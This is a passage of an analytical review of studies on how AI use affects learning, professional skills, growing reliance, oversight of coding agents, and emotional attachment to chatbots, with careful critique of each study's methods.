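The best evidence of missed learning comes from a Turkish high school. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment there with nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. The researchers assigned classes at random to different kinds of practice and kept the rest of the session the same. Some classes had only their notes and textbooks, while others also had either an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 or a guarded version of it. The guarded version had the correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints but not answers.

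An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that students without AI averaged 28 out of 100 on the practice problems, compared with about 42 for those using the ordinary chatbot and about 65 for those using the guarded tutor. On the exam, students who had practised without AI averaged 32, those who had used the ordinary chatbot about 27, and those who had used the guarded tutor about 32. The ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores by 17%, while the guarded tutor made almost no difference to them, even though it had more than doubled practice scores.

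Low effort is a less convincing explanation here than in the fraction experiments, because the exam counted towards students' grades. All the groups had also been taught the same kind of lesson minutes earlier, so the students with the chatbot had probably learned less from their practice. But they thought they had learned as much as the students without AI, and those with the guarded tutor wrongly believed they had done better on the exam.

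The ordinary chatbot gave the right answer to a practice problem only 51% of the time, so it might have harmed students by misleading them. Bastani and colleagues checked this by matching each exam problem to a similar practice problem. Students who had used the chatbot did not do reliably worse on exam problems whose practice versions it had tended to get wrong. The researchers think students used it as a crutch, and the message students sent most often was "What is the answer?" The fraction experiments support this explanation, because people did worse after using a chatbot that had all the right answers.

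Adults at work can miss out on learning a skill in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that handle several tasks at once. None of them knew Trio beforehand, so they had no skill in it to lose. Anthropic, which makes Claude and published the study, says the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers. The researchers randomly assigned them to write two features with or without an AI assistant, then quizzed everyone without AI.

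The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the other group averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which programmers must do when AI writes the code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing requests to the assistant.

People may learn less with AI because they think less while using it. Georgiou (2025), in *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, randomly assigned 40 current and former students to write an argumentative essay with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT rated their mental engagement during the task at 2.95 out of 5, compared with 4.19 for the others. Georgiou did not test whether anyone wrote worse later.

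These experiments measure learning directly but cover few people. Records of AI use cover many more people but, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, they don't show whether anyone has learned anything. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) tries to measure learning at a larger scale, using millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. It relies on differences in how easily AI can do each problem and how closely students are supervised at different times. It concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the conclusion depends on ruling out other explanations. FutureEd, an education think tank, cautions that the study doesn't settle how much AI is harming learning.

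### Skills that people may lose

To show that AI weakens an existing skill, researchers need to study people who had that skill before they started using AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the clinics began using AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. They used it on some days and not on others.

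Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

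*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises several objections that critics have raised. One is that the earlier and later patients differed. A larger share of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. The later patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both differences and still found a decline, though other differences may remain.

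Another objection is that other measures did not fall significantly, but this is weaker evidence against a loss of skill than it sounds. The average number of adenomas found per patient fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, as did the main measure, but the number varies too much between patients for the study to rule out chance. Detection of advanced adenomas stayed level, but they are so rare that the study could easily have missed a decline of a fifth.

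A more serious worry is that the doctors may have found less because they were busier. The numbers in the paper imply 795 eligible colonoscopies in the period before AI and 1,382, with and without AI, in the period after, even leaving out the first hundred at each clinic. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which could affect detection considerably. Without those times, nobody can tell whether the doctors lost skill or just had less time for each inspection.

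A later trial found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a growth at least 5 millimetres wide. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were no better or worse without AI than before they had used it.

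If the two detection measures are comparable, the Norwegian result makes a lasting decline as large as the Polish one unlikely among experienced doctors. But both studies could be right. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline might disappear once doctors stop using AI. In that case, it would look more like reduced attention than lost skill.

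The Norwegian trial has its own weaknesses. AI didn't help the experienced doctors find more growths, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes a better test. Researchers would give a tool to teams in random order until every team had it, and test people's unaided work along the way. During the rollout, some teams would have used the tool for months and others not at all, so a busy winter would affect both groups. Randomly giving some teams extra unaided practice would show whether lost practice had caused any decline. The paper also presents the random rollout as a way to separate lost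 skill from changes in effort. That seems optimistic, because a team that the tool had made careless would score just like one that had lost its skill. Taking the tool away for a few weeks and testing again, as in Norway, would help distinguish the two.

### Help that leaves people able to work alone

The guarded tutor in Turkey avoided the harm, but students who used it learned no more than those with textbooks. Other studies have found gains. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised maths with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Learning gains were 17% with ChatGPT's help and 1.85% with none. Gains with the human tutors' help were slightly smaller than with ChatGPT's, but the difference could be due to chance. ChatGPT had prepared explanations for people to learn from, and an explanation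 gives the learner more to work through than a bare answer.

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, a 2025 randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues cited in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), found a specially designed AI tutor more effective than good classroom teaching. In medicine, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own than doctors who trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so the AI group may simply have had stronger trainees.

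Even with an ordinary assistant, some people seem to learn well. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers who had AI and sorted them by how they used it:

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the rest | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 86% |
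| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI. They finished faster than everyone except those who delegated everything, so learning took them little extra time. The 86% is high but comes from only two people. People also chose their own approach, as with the hints in the fraction experiment, and keener programmers may ask better questions.

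Help that teaches may also be less useful in the moment. When the chatbot in the misinformation study asked guiding questions, people tended to spot fewer fakes during the conversation but more on their own afterwards. The correlations are weak, and the researchers examined many conversational strategies, so this could be due to chance. If it is real, people who judge a chatbot by how well they do while using it will tend to prefer the kind that teaches them less.

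Ren and Cho made a similar point about tools that ask students to try first. The Turkish students could not choose another tool, because a teacher and another staff member made sure they opened only the program they had been given. Liu and colleagues expect tutors that ask questions to help only slightly outside a classroom.

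## Does the same person's reliance grow over time?

Some people's reliance grows over time, but there is little evidence that most people's does. When Suh and colleagues followed 114 adults for 14 months, the group's average score on a dependence questionnaire rose, but only 41% of participants scored higher at the end than at the start. As a group, ChatGPT's earliest users were sending more messages in 2025 than ever before, but the published totals don't show how many of them had increased their use.

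The loop described earlier predicts growth, but Ruth's reliance could also level off once she has handed over everything she wants to.

### Why rising totals can mislead

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that people sent ChatGPT about 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a year later. Much of this growth came from new users, as the number of weekly users rose from almost 350 million in late 2024 to more than 700 million by the end of July 2025.

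The average number of messages per user can also rise without anyone sending more. Suppose ten people at Ruth's agency each send a chatbot 10 messages a week, and the agency then hires ten more who each send 30. The average doubles to 20. It can also rise when light users quit. If five people each send 4 messages a week and five each send 16, the average is 10. After the five light users quit, it is 16.

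In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that newcomers had changed the overall pattern of use at Bing Copilot, a Microsoft chatbot. In random samples of each day's conversations from April to September 2024, requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6% of tasks, while simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49%. Users' sentences also became about 50% longer.

Hicke and Tomlinson then looked at the full histories of 11,905 people who seemed new to the chatbot because they hadn't used it in the previous three months. These people changed far less. Their sentences grew by only 6 to 10%, and they kept bringing much the same kinds of task. The overall trends came mainly from later arrivals, who used the chatbot differently from the start. People who went on to use it on many days also made more complex requests and did more professional work early on. Anyone comparing heavy and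 light users at a single moment could easily mistake this difference between people for an effect of time.

The study is better evidence about how people use a chatbot than about how much they rely on it. Hicke and Tomlinson tracked each person's history by days of Copilot use instead of calendar days, so someone who went from using it one day a week to five could look stable. Changes in opposite directions could also cancel out in the averages.

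### The same 114 adults, three times

Suh and colleagues' survey followed up on an experiment from the summer of 2024. The original researchers asked 89 American adults to use a chatbot for at least 10 minutes a day for five weeks, for social and emotional conversations such as talking through personal struggles. Another 60 used AI as they normally would. Participants answered questionnaires before and after the five weeks, and 114 of the 149 answered again a year later.

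| Average score | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI dependence (5 to 20) | 6.01 | 6.33 | 6.87 |
| Motivation to use AI (1 to 4) | 2.13 | 2.36 | 2.17 |
| Positive attitudes to AI (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 |
| Negative attitudes to AI (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 |

The increase in dependence over the first five weeks could be due to chance, but the increase over the whole period probably isn't. The early increase may still be real, since it makes up more than a third of the total rise (0.32 of 0.86 points) and the study may have been too small to detect a change of that size.

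Even the final average is less than two points above the lowest possible score. But the 41% of participants whose scores rose must have gained at least two points each on average, since the other 59% stayed level or fell. So it seems that a sizeable minority became noticeably more dependent, rather than everyone becoming slightly more so.

During the follow-up year, dependence rose while motivation fell, and people's attitudes to AI, both positive and negative, became weaker. Motivation had risen during the experiment, so it hardly changed over the full 14 months. People may have begun to use AI from habit, which doesn't require much enthusiasm. Or AI may have become ordinary, like email, which few people feel strongly about but most office workers would struggle without. The averages don't show which explanation is right, or even whether the people who became more dependent were the ones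 who lost motivation.

It is also unclear how much of the rise was due to time itself. Chatbots improved a lot between 2024 and 2025, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate changes in the products from changes in the people. Public discussion of AI dependence may also have made participants more willing to call themselves dependent. The questionnaire measures how dependent people feel and doesn't test how they cope without AI. Some participants already used AI heavily in June 2024, so their first scores don't provide a baseline from before they used it.

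A newer survey is larger but gives less evidence about reliance. 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes how Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and questioned 624 of them again six months later. Their average rating of their own competence fell from 4.21 to 4.12, the only one of four wellbeing measures to fall by more than chance would explain. This fits the loop if people were losing skills, but the drop is small, and more than two-thirds of the original group are missing from the comparison. In March, 69% said they could easily go a day without AI if they wanted to, while over a third said they sometimes used it from habit rather than need. Those answers come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether reliance grew.

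### Does purpose matter more than frequency?

Suh and colleagues also tested whether people's motivations for using AI predicted trouble controlling their use a year later. In August 2025, participants completed a version of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, with answers averaged into a score from 1 to 5. Escaping from stress, relieving loneliness, entertainment, and practical goals such as finding information each predicted higher scores. People who had reported any wish to use AI for escape or company scored about half a point higher than those who had reported none.

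The researchers then asked whether motivated people scored higher on problematic use because they used AI more often or because they used it for emotional purposes. They split the link between motivation and problematic use into two steps, measured in standard units, where one unit is a typical difference between people. Someone one unit higher in overall motivation in 2024 was 0.58 units higher in emotional use in 2025. Among equally motivated people, each unit of emotional use went with 0.55 units more problematic use. Emotional use accounts for 0.58 × 0.55, or 0.32, of the total link of 0.54. The same calculation for frequency of use gives 0.33 × 0.29, or about 0.10.

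Emotional use accounts for 60% of the link and frequency of use for 18%. When Suh and colleagues analyzed both routes together, along with two other purposes, the estimate for emotional use was still much larger than the one for frequency (0.28 against 0.05). Emotional use also accounted for most of the link among people with practical motivations. They warn that the exact percentages are unstable in such a small sample, so the order matters more than the sizes.

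The comparison may somewhat understate the importance of frequency because the researchers measured it coarsely. They asked how often people used each of 13 AI products and kept only each person's highest answer. The highest option was "multiple times per day", so someone who asked three quick questions a day could get the same score as someone who chatted for six hours.

The measure of emotional use is also imperfect. One of its two statements, "to overcome certain difficulties", could refer to a practical problem such as a broken spreadsheet. The other, "to manage my feelings", resembles an item on the problematic use scale about relieving helplessness or anxiety. The result held when Suh and colleagues removed that scale item and when they used each of the two statements alone.

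The larger difficulty is that participants reported their purposes and their problematic use in the same survey. Emotional use may have led to loss of control, or people who were already losing control may have started turning to AI for comfort. Suh and colleagues measured purpose only once, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether anyone made the "drift toward emotional use purpose" they describe.

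The original experiment is a rough test of cause and effect because the researchers told some participants to have emotional chats with AI. A year later, those participants averaged 1.68 on problematic use and the others averaged 1.52, a difference that could easily be chance. This is evidence against the idea that a few weeks of emotional chats cause lasting trouble, though a study of this size could miss a modest effect. The result may not apply to someone who turns to a chatbot every night because nobody else is awake.

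All of these results concern people who had few problems with their AI use. Only seven of the 114 scored above the midpoint of the problematic use scale, and nobody averaged as high as "somewhat agree". Three were aged 18 to 25. The 35 people who didn't return for the follow-up were younger and more impulsive, and 74% of them had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed. Those who left had been no more dependent on AI in August 2024 than those who stayed, but the study may have lost some of the people most likely to develop problems.

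### What usage records add

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they signed up and found that messages per weekly active user had risen in every group. This finding comes from message records, so it doesn't depend on people's memories or on how they see themselves. But the average counts only people who used ChatGPT in a given week, so it would rise if light users left, even if nobody who stayed sent more messages.

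The total number of messages each group sends is better evidence, because people who leave can only lower it. The total for the earliest users declined somewhat during 2023, began growing again in late 2024, and by mid-2025 was higher than ever, so at least some of them must have been sending more messages than before. The growth could still come from a small number of very heavy users, and the 2023 decline shows that use can fall for a long time before it rises.

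Chatterji and colleagues think use grew because the models improved and people gradually discovered new uses for them. Use could grow for either reason without anyone becoming dependent. People also began using ChatGPT more for things outside work. Work-related messages fell from 47% of the total in June 2024 to 27% a year later, mainly because existing users changed what they asked about.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first 28 days, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The sample covers accounts opened from mid-October 2025, with activity up to the end of May 2026, so only those opened by about the end of November had time to reach six months. OpenAI doesn't explain whether people who stopped using ChatGPT are counted as sending zero messages or excluded. If they are excluded,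 some of the 50% increase may come from light users leaving.

The doubling in kinds of task is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the count is cumulative and can never go down. Suppose Ruth uses ChatGPT for four things in her first month, tries four others once each, and then uses it only for emails. By this measure the breadth of her use has doubled, even though she now uses it for one thing. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot users did narrow their use. The number of different kinds of task and topic fell by about 10 to 30% between the first quarter of a person's history and the last.

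Growth within companies is even harder to interpret. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied firms that had adopted the workplace version of ChatGPT by June 2025. By March 2026, ChatGPT was producing almost four times as much text for them. But firms can give accounts to more of their staff, and answers can get longer, so the increase doesn't mean that any one employee relied on it four times as much.

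### Letting an agent act without asking

Reliance on an AI agent can also grow when people stop checking each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs computer code. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions.

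Anthropic interprets this as a steady build-up of trust. That is plausible, but users with few sessions and users with many may be different kinds of people. The study covered users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and was published five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to average about five a day. Such people might have preferred automatic approval from their first week, just as Copilot's heaviest users stood out early. Following the same users from their tenth session to their 750th would show which explanation is right.

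Experienced users kept paying attention. They interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. This partly follows from the change in approval, because someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one beforehand and has less need to interrupt. Ruth would be doing the same if she let an agent book repairs without asking her, then stepped in when it booked a roofer to fix a boiler.

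Users who stop approving each of an agent's actions may also give up less oversight than it seems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, though they rejected 39% of overall plans. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it, while an automatic checker caught 89% of the same commands.

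Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time. Among those who had already seen 50 or more requests, about 5% blocked it. This suggests that people can start to over-rely on AI within a single session. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the hastier ones. The testers also knew they were in a test and weren't working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful. Anthropic published these results to explain a change to its own product, although the low rate even among fresh testers is hard to dismiss.

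On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the automatic checker the default for new sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Usage records from before August are some evidence of how many people chose to stop approving actions. Later records are weaker evidence, because a user who never opens the settings could go from approving every action to approving very few without trusting the agent more.

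### People who cut back

Some people seem to be relying on AI less. *Rise of the AI refuseniks* (Nield, 2026), a July article in TechRadar, reports a survey by Future, TechRadar's publisher. According to one headline, heavy daily use has fallen by 31% in a year. According to another, 31% of people are giving up AI in favour of human interaction. These findings are very different, and because they share a number, it is risky to quote either without seeing the survey's questions.

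The 31% fall in the first headline could mean that heavy users went from 20% of people to about 14%, or from 50% to 19% if it means percentage points. "Heavy" could refer to hours, messages or the number of times someone opens a chatbot. Unless Future questioned the same people in both years, the fall could also come from a different mix of respondents. Rising totals have the same problem. The survey is a reason to doubt that everyone's reliance is growing, but it is not good evidence of how many people have cut back. *You can stop using AI* (Vargas, 2026) describes a British survey from the same month that found people deliberately limiting their use, which suggests that some of the decline is a choice.

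The number of heavy users can fall while their total messages increase. For example, 20 heavy users might each send 50 messages a day. If six of them quit over the next year and the other 14 increase to 80 each, the number of heavy users falls by 30%, but their combined messages rise from 1,000 a day to 1,120. A survey measuring how many people use AI heavily would show a decline, while the AI company's message records would show growth.

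The studies also cover different people at different times. The sign-up groups in *How People Use ChatGPT* stop in 2025, and OpenAI's newer figures on individual use include only accounts opened since October 2025. If someone joined in 2023 and grew tired of ChatGPT in 2026, that change would appear in the Future survey's decline but not in either set of records.

Using AI less does not always make a person less dependent on it. Ruth might stop asking a chatbot for recipes, film suggestions and help with birthday messages, and no longer count as a heavy user, but still be unable to answer her ninety emails a day without it. Counting her messages would not show this dependence, though asking how much she would have to be paid to give up the chatbot might reveal it.

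## How does practical use turn into companionship?

Ruth could start confiding in her chatbot without wanting a companion. Suppose a tenant sends her an abusive message at eleven at night. She pastes it in, asks for a calm reply, and adds that this is the third such message this week and she can't sleep. The chatbot drafts the reply and adds a few kind lines about how draining this must be, and she responds to those lines before sending the email. A week later, she opens the chatbot just to talk about an argument with her sister.

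In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that people usually start turning to AI for emotional support by accident, while using it for a task, much as coworkers become friends by working together. They also argue that a good experience with AI makes people more likely to turn to it the next time they are upset, and less likely to turn to another person.

### Why a chatbot can become the easier listener

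People often need comfort late at night, during work or just after a fight, when their friends may be asleep or busy. A chatbot answers within seconds at any hour. Even when a friend is free, some people may worry about embarrassing themselves or being a burden, but not when they talk to a chatbot.

Many chatbots also store details from earlier conversations. After a year of emails, Ruth's chatbot has a record of the difficult tenant, the extra sixty flats and the bad nights. A friend she hasn't called since spring would need the whole story. So the details she typed in to get better emails also make the chatbot easier to confide in. Shi and colleagues want regulators to limit this kind of memory in emotional conversations because they think it speeds up attachment.

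Ruth's preference could then sustain itself, because she learns only about the listener she chooses. Suppose that, on a 10-point scale of helpfulness, she expects a talk with her sister to rate 7 and a chat with an AI chatbot to rate 4. One night her sister is asleep, and the chat rates 8, so she starts trying the chatbot first. She will notice if it begins to disappoint her, but not if a talk with her sister would now rate 9. Her sister will also know less and less about her life, which makes each call harder to start.

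The evidence that practical use leads to companionship is weaker than the explanation of how it could. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about AI companions, which suggests that many members had not been looking for one. Because people join such a forum after they have become attached, their stories show that this can happen, but not what share of people who ask AI for help with tasks like emails become attached to it.

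Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes research in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. Most of the young people who had an AI companion said it was easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

### How many people confide in AI

In November 2026 Gallup published a study of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, run with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. The sample was 15,925 people, according to Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian press report. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 82% had used AI to look something up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. So at least half of those who asked for advice had not used it as a companion, or didn't call it that. Around 93% had at least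 one strong friendship in person.

Young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for company. In most countries, those who had an AI companion most often rated the relationship as medium quality. Almost half of users in Australia rated it highly, compared with 12% in Poland.

The best-known figure for adults comes from a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center and the Washington Post. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet are "AI companion users", meaning they had used a chatbot in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes. One of these was amusement, which 66% of the group reported. Only 20% of the group, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to AI because they felt lonely, and 31%, or about 8% of adult internet users, considered their chatbot a friend.

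People can find AI easy to talk to and still prefer talking to friends and family. In the Elon survey, 39% of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people. Yet 59% would generally rather talk to friends and family, 27% valued both about equally, and 11% would rather talk to AI.

Most of the group used ChatGPT (83%), while 8% used Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. This fits the argument that people find comfort in general-purpose products, but the evidence is weak because participants were recruited from users of products such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

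Many people can turn to AI for emotional support even if only a small share of conversations involve it. Shi and colleagues cite a national survey in which about 25% of American users had sought emotional support from AI, and company reports in which about 3% of interactions involved it. If everyone used AI equally often, those 25% would account for the 3% by seeking support in about one in eight of their interactions.

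Some young people already turn to AI first when they have a worry. iNews24 (2026), a South Korean news site, describes a recruitment company's survey of 1,110 young jobseekers. Asked whom they turn to first with a worry, 31% said a friend, 26% AI and 18% family.

### A month of daily conversations

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether talking to a chatbot changes people, which surveys can't show. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the trial, in which 981 adults had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants received $100 for completing the study, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), so many may have kept going for the money.

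The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three topic groups and one of three ways of using the chatbot. One group discussed a personal question each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Another discussed impersonal questions, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the third chose their own topics. Within each group, some people typed, some spoke to a chatbot with a neutral, professional manner, and some spoke to a more expressive one.

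Participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Most talked little. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged just under 28.

The table shows regression coefficients, which estimate how each factor was associated with a person's score at the end of the month, after adjusting for their score at the start. Positive coefficients mean worse outcomes.

| Outcome | Personal topics rather than free choice (random) | Expressive voice rather than text (random) | More time per day (people's own choice) |
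| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loneliness (scored 1 to 4) | +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | −0.06 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent than conversations on topics of their own choice. This counts against the idea that confiding in a chatbot quickly makes people need it. The expressive voice also didn't make people more dependent than text did. People who typed revealed more about themselves, perhaps because no one could overhear them. They also asked for more help with drafting documents, so people used text for both practical requests and confidences.

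All these differences are tiny, and they are harder to interpret than random assignment suggests, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent, which the assignments themselves affected. People who chose their own topics talked for 6.0 minutes a day, compared with 5.1 for those assigned personal topics. People who talked longer also tended to end up lonelier and more dependent, so leaving out the adjustment would probably shrink the difference in loneliness and widen the one in dependence, which makes the finding on dependence the more reliable of the two.

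The links with time spent talking to the chatbot are harder to interpret. People who talked longer ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But someone whose relationship ended in week two might become lonelier and also spend more evenings with the chatbot, which would produce the same pattern as if the chatbot had caused the loneliness. To find out whether talking longer causes these changes, researchers would have to assign some people to talk for half an hour a day and others for five minutes.

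Heavy use was associated with more emotional dependence among people who discussed impersonal topics than among those who chose their own topics. Fang and colleagues wonder whether some people come to rely on a chatbot for decisions rather than comfort. The questionnaire may also fail to distinguish the two, because it measures both needing the chatbot and feeling distressed when separated from it. Ruth, with her ninety emails, might say she needed her chatbot but felt no affection for it.

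The month-long trial may have been too short, or measured too late, to catch some effects. It first measured dependence after a week of use, so it would have missed any earlier jump. Loneliness and socialising with other people both fell slightly across the whole sample, but the trial had no group that went without AI, so either change could have been due to the time of year.

This trial seems to conflict with the one-year survey by Suh and colleagues, in which using AI for emotional purposes predicted problematic use better than frequency of use did. The results may differ because people in the survey chose their own purposes, while the trial's participants were asked to reflect on gratitude. People who seek comfort from AI on their own may already be struggling.

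### Does a good experience change whom people turn to?

Shi and colleagues base their case for path dependence mainly on another result from the same trial. At the start and end of the month, participants said whether they would rather confide in a person or an AI about personal matters.

| Assigned topic | Change in preference for humans | Change in preference for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
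| Free choice | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Impersonal | Negligible | Negligible |

This is good evidence that personal conversations with AI shift people's stated preferences. Participants were assigned their topics at random, and those given impersonal ones used the same chatbot for about as long without changing their preferences. A general trend in favour of AI would have shifted their preferences too.

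The study by Shi and colleagues is much weaker evidence that people come to use AI for emotional support without setting out to. The researchers gave a personal question every day to the people whose preferences changed most, so those people did not drift from practical tasks into personal topics on their own. Those with impersonal topics came closest to ordinary practical use, and their preferences hardly changed. Shi and colleagues conclude that path dependence is "a feature of ordinary exposure", but the result for the impersonal group suggests that exposure alone is not enough. The best support for their claim comes from the people who chose their own topics, because their preferences still moved towards AI even though nobody told them to discuss their feelings.

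The trial measured emotional dependence separately from preference for AI as a listener. People assigned personal topics shifted most towards preferring AI as a listener, but ended up less emotionally dependent on it than people who chose their own topics. So liking AI more as a source of support is different from needing it, at least over a month. People also initially preferred humans, so a shift of about 10% does not necessarily mean they ended up preferring AI.

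The trial also did not track what people did the next time they were upset, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may not match behaviour. Fang and colleagues asked how much people socialised. They found that conversations on personal topics were associated with less socialising among people who had socialised little to begin with. A growing preference for AI would matter most for this group, but the effect was small and could be due to chance, because the researchers tested many such combinations.

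People's preferences may also change simply because they learned something. In a week-long experiment with a companion chatbot, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people underestimated how much the chatbot would relieve their loneliness. If Ruth expects useless platitudes and gets a helpful conversation, she is right to think better of the chatbot. Path dependence would also require her early choices to make it harder to go back to her sister. Researchers could test this by randomly steering upset people towards a friend or a chatbot once, then letting them choose for several months. Yu and colleagues found that using AI for one task made people more likely to choose it for the next, but nobody in that experiment was looking for comfort.

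### Growing attached to a new chatbot

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, first surveyed 303 American users of Replika and Character.ai about their AI companions. Then 110 of these users began weekly conversations with a new chatbot, identified only as Study Bot, which had no personality of its own and used the text of earlier conversations as context. After each conversation, they rated Study Bot on the same questions. Eighty-four people remained by week 4.

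Hwang and colleagues report that people's ratings of Study Bot moved closer to their ratings of their own companions from the third week. They conclude that companionship can develop within a few conversations. The table shows how much higher people rated their own companions than Study Bot, mostly on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
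| Engagement | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Closeness, such as finding it irreplaceable | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Expected distress if they lost access | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The gaps narrowed after week 2, but only because they had widened so much after week 1. By the end, Study Bot stood about where it had after one conversation. The same pattern would appear if the novelty wore off and partly returned, or if people who disliked the chatbot dropped out. Hwang and colleagues also fitted curves that predict identical ratings after a few more conversations. But those curves keep bending upwards, so they would soon predict far higher ratings for the test chatbot than for people's own companions.

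People already rated Study Bot highly on the first day, and those who felt strongly about their own companions tended to respond strongly to it as well. Habits of confiding may carry over from one chatbot to the next (a form of path dependence), or some people may warm to any chatbot. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because everyone in it already had a companion. For the same reason, it offers little evidence about someone like Ruth, who began with emails. Study Bot's instructions also began "You are an AI companion", so it was not quite a plain assistant.

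### Comfort and loneliness

Talking to a chatbot can make people feel better. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, people were less lonely after each daily session than before it, and on most days less lonely than a comparison group. The average drop per session was small, about a fifth of the typical difference in loneliness between people. Loneliness also fell over the week in the comparison group, possibly because the researchers' daily questions felt like someone checking in. The main analysis covered only people who completed all seven days, and they may have liked the chatbot more than those who dropped out.

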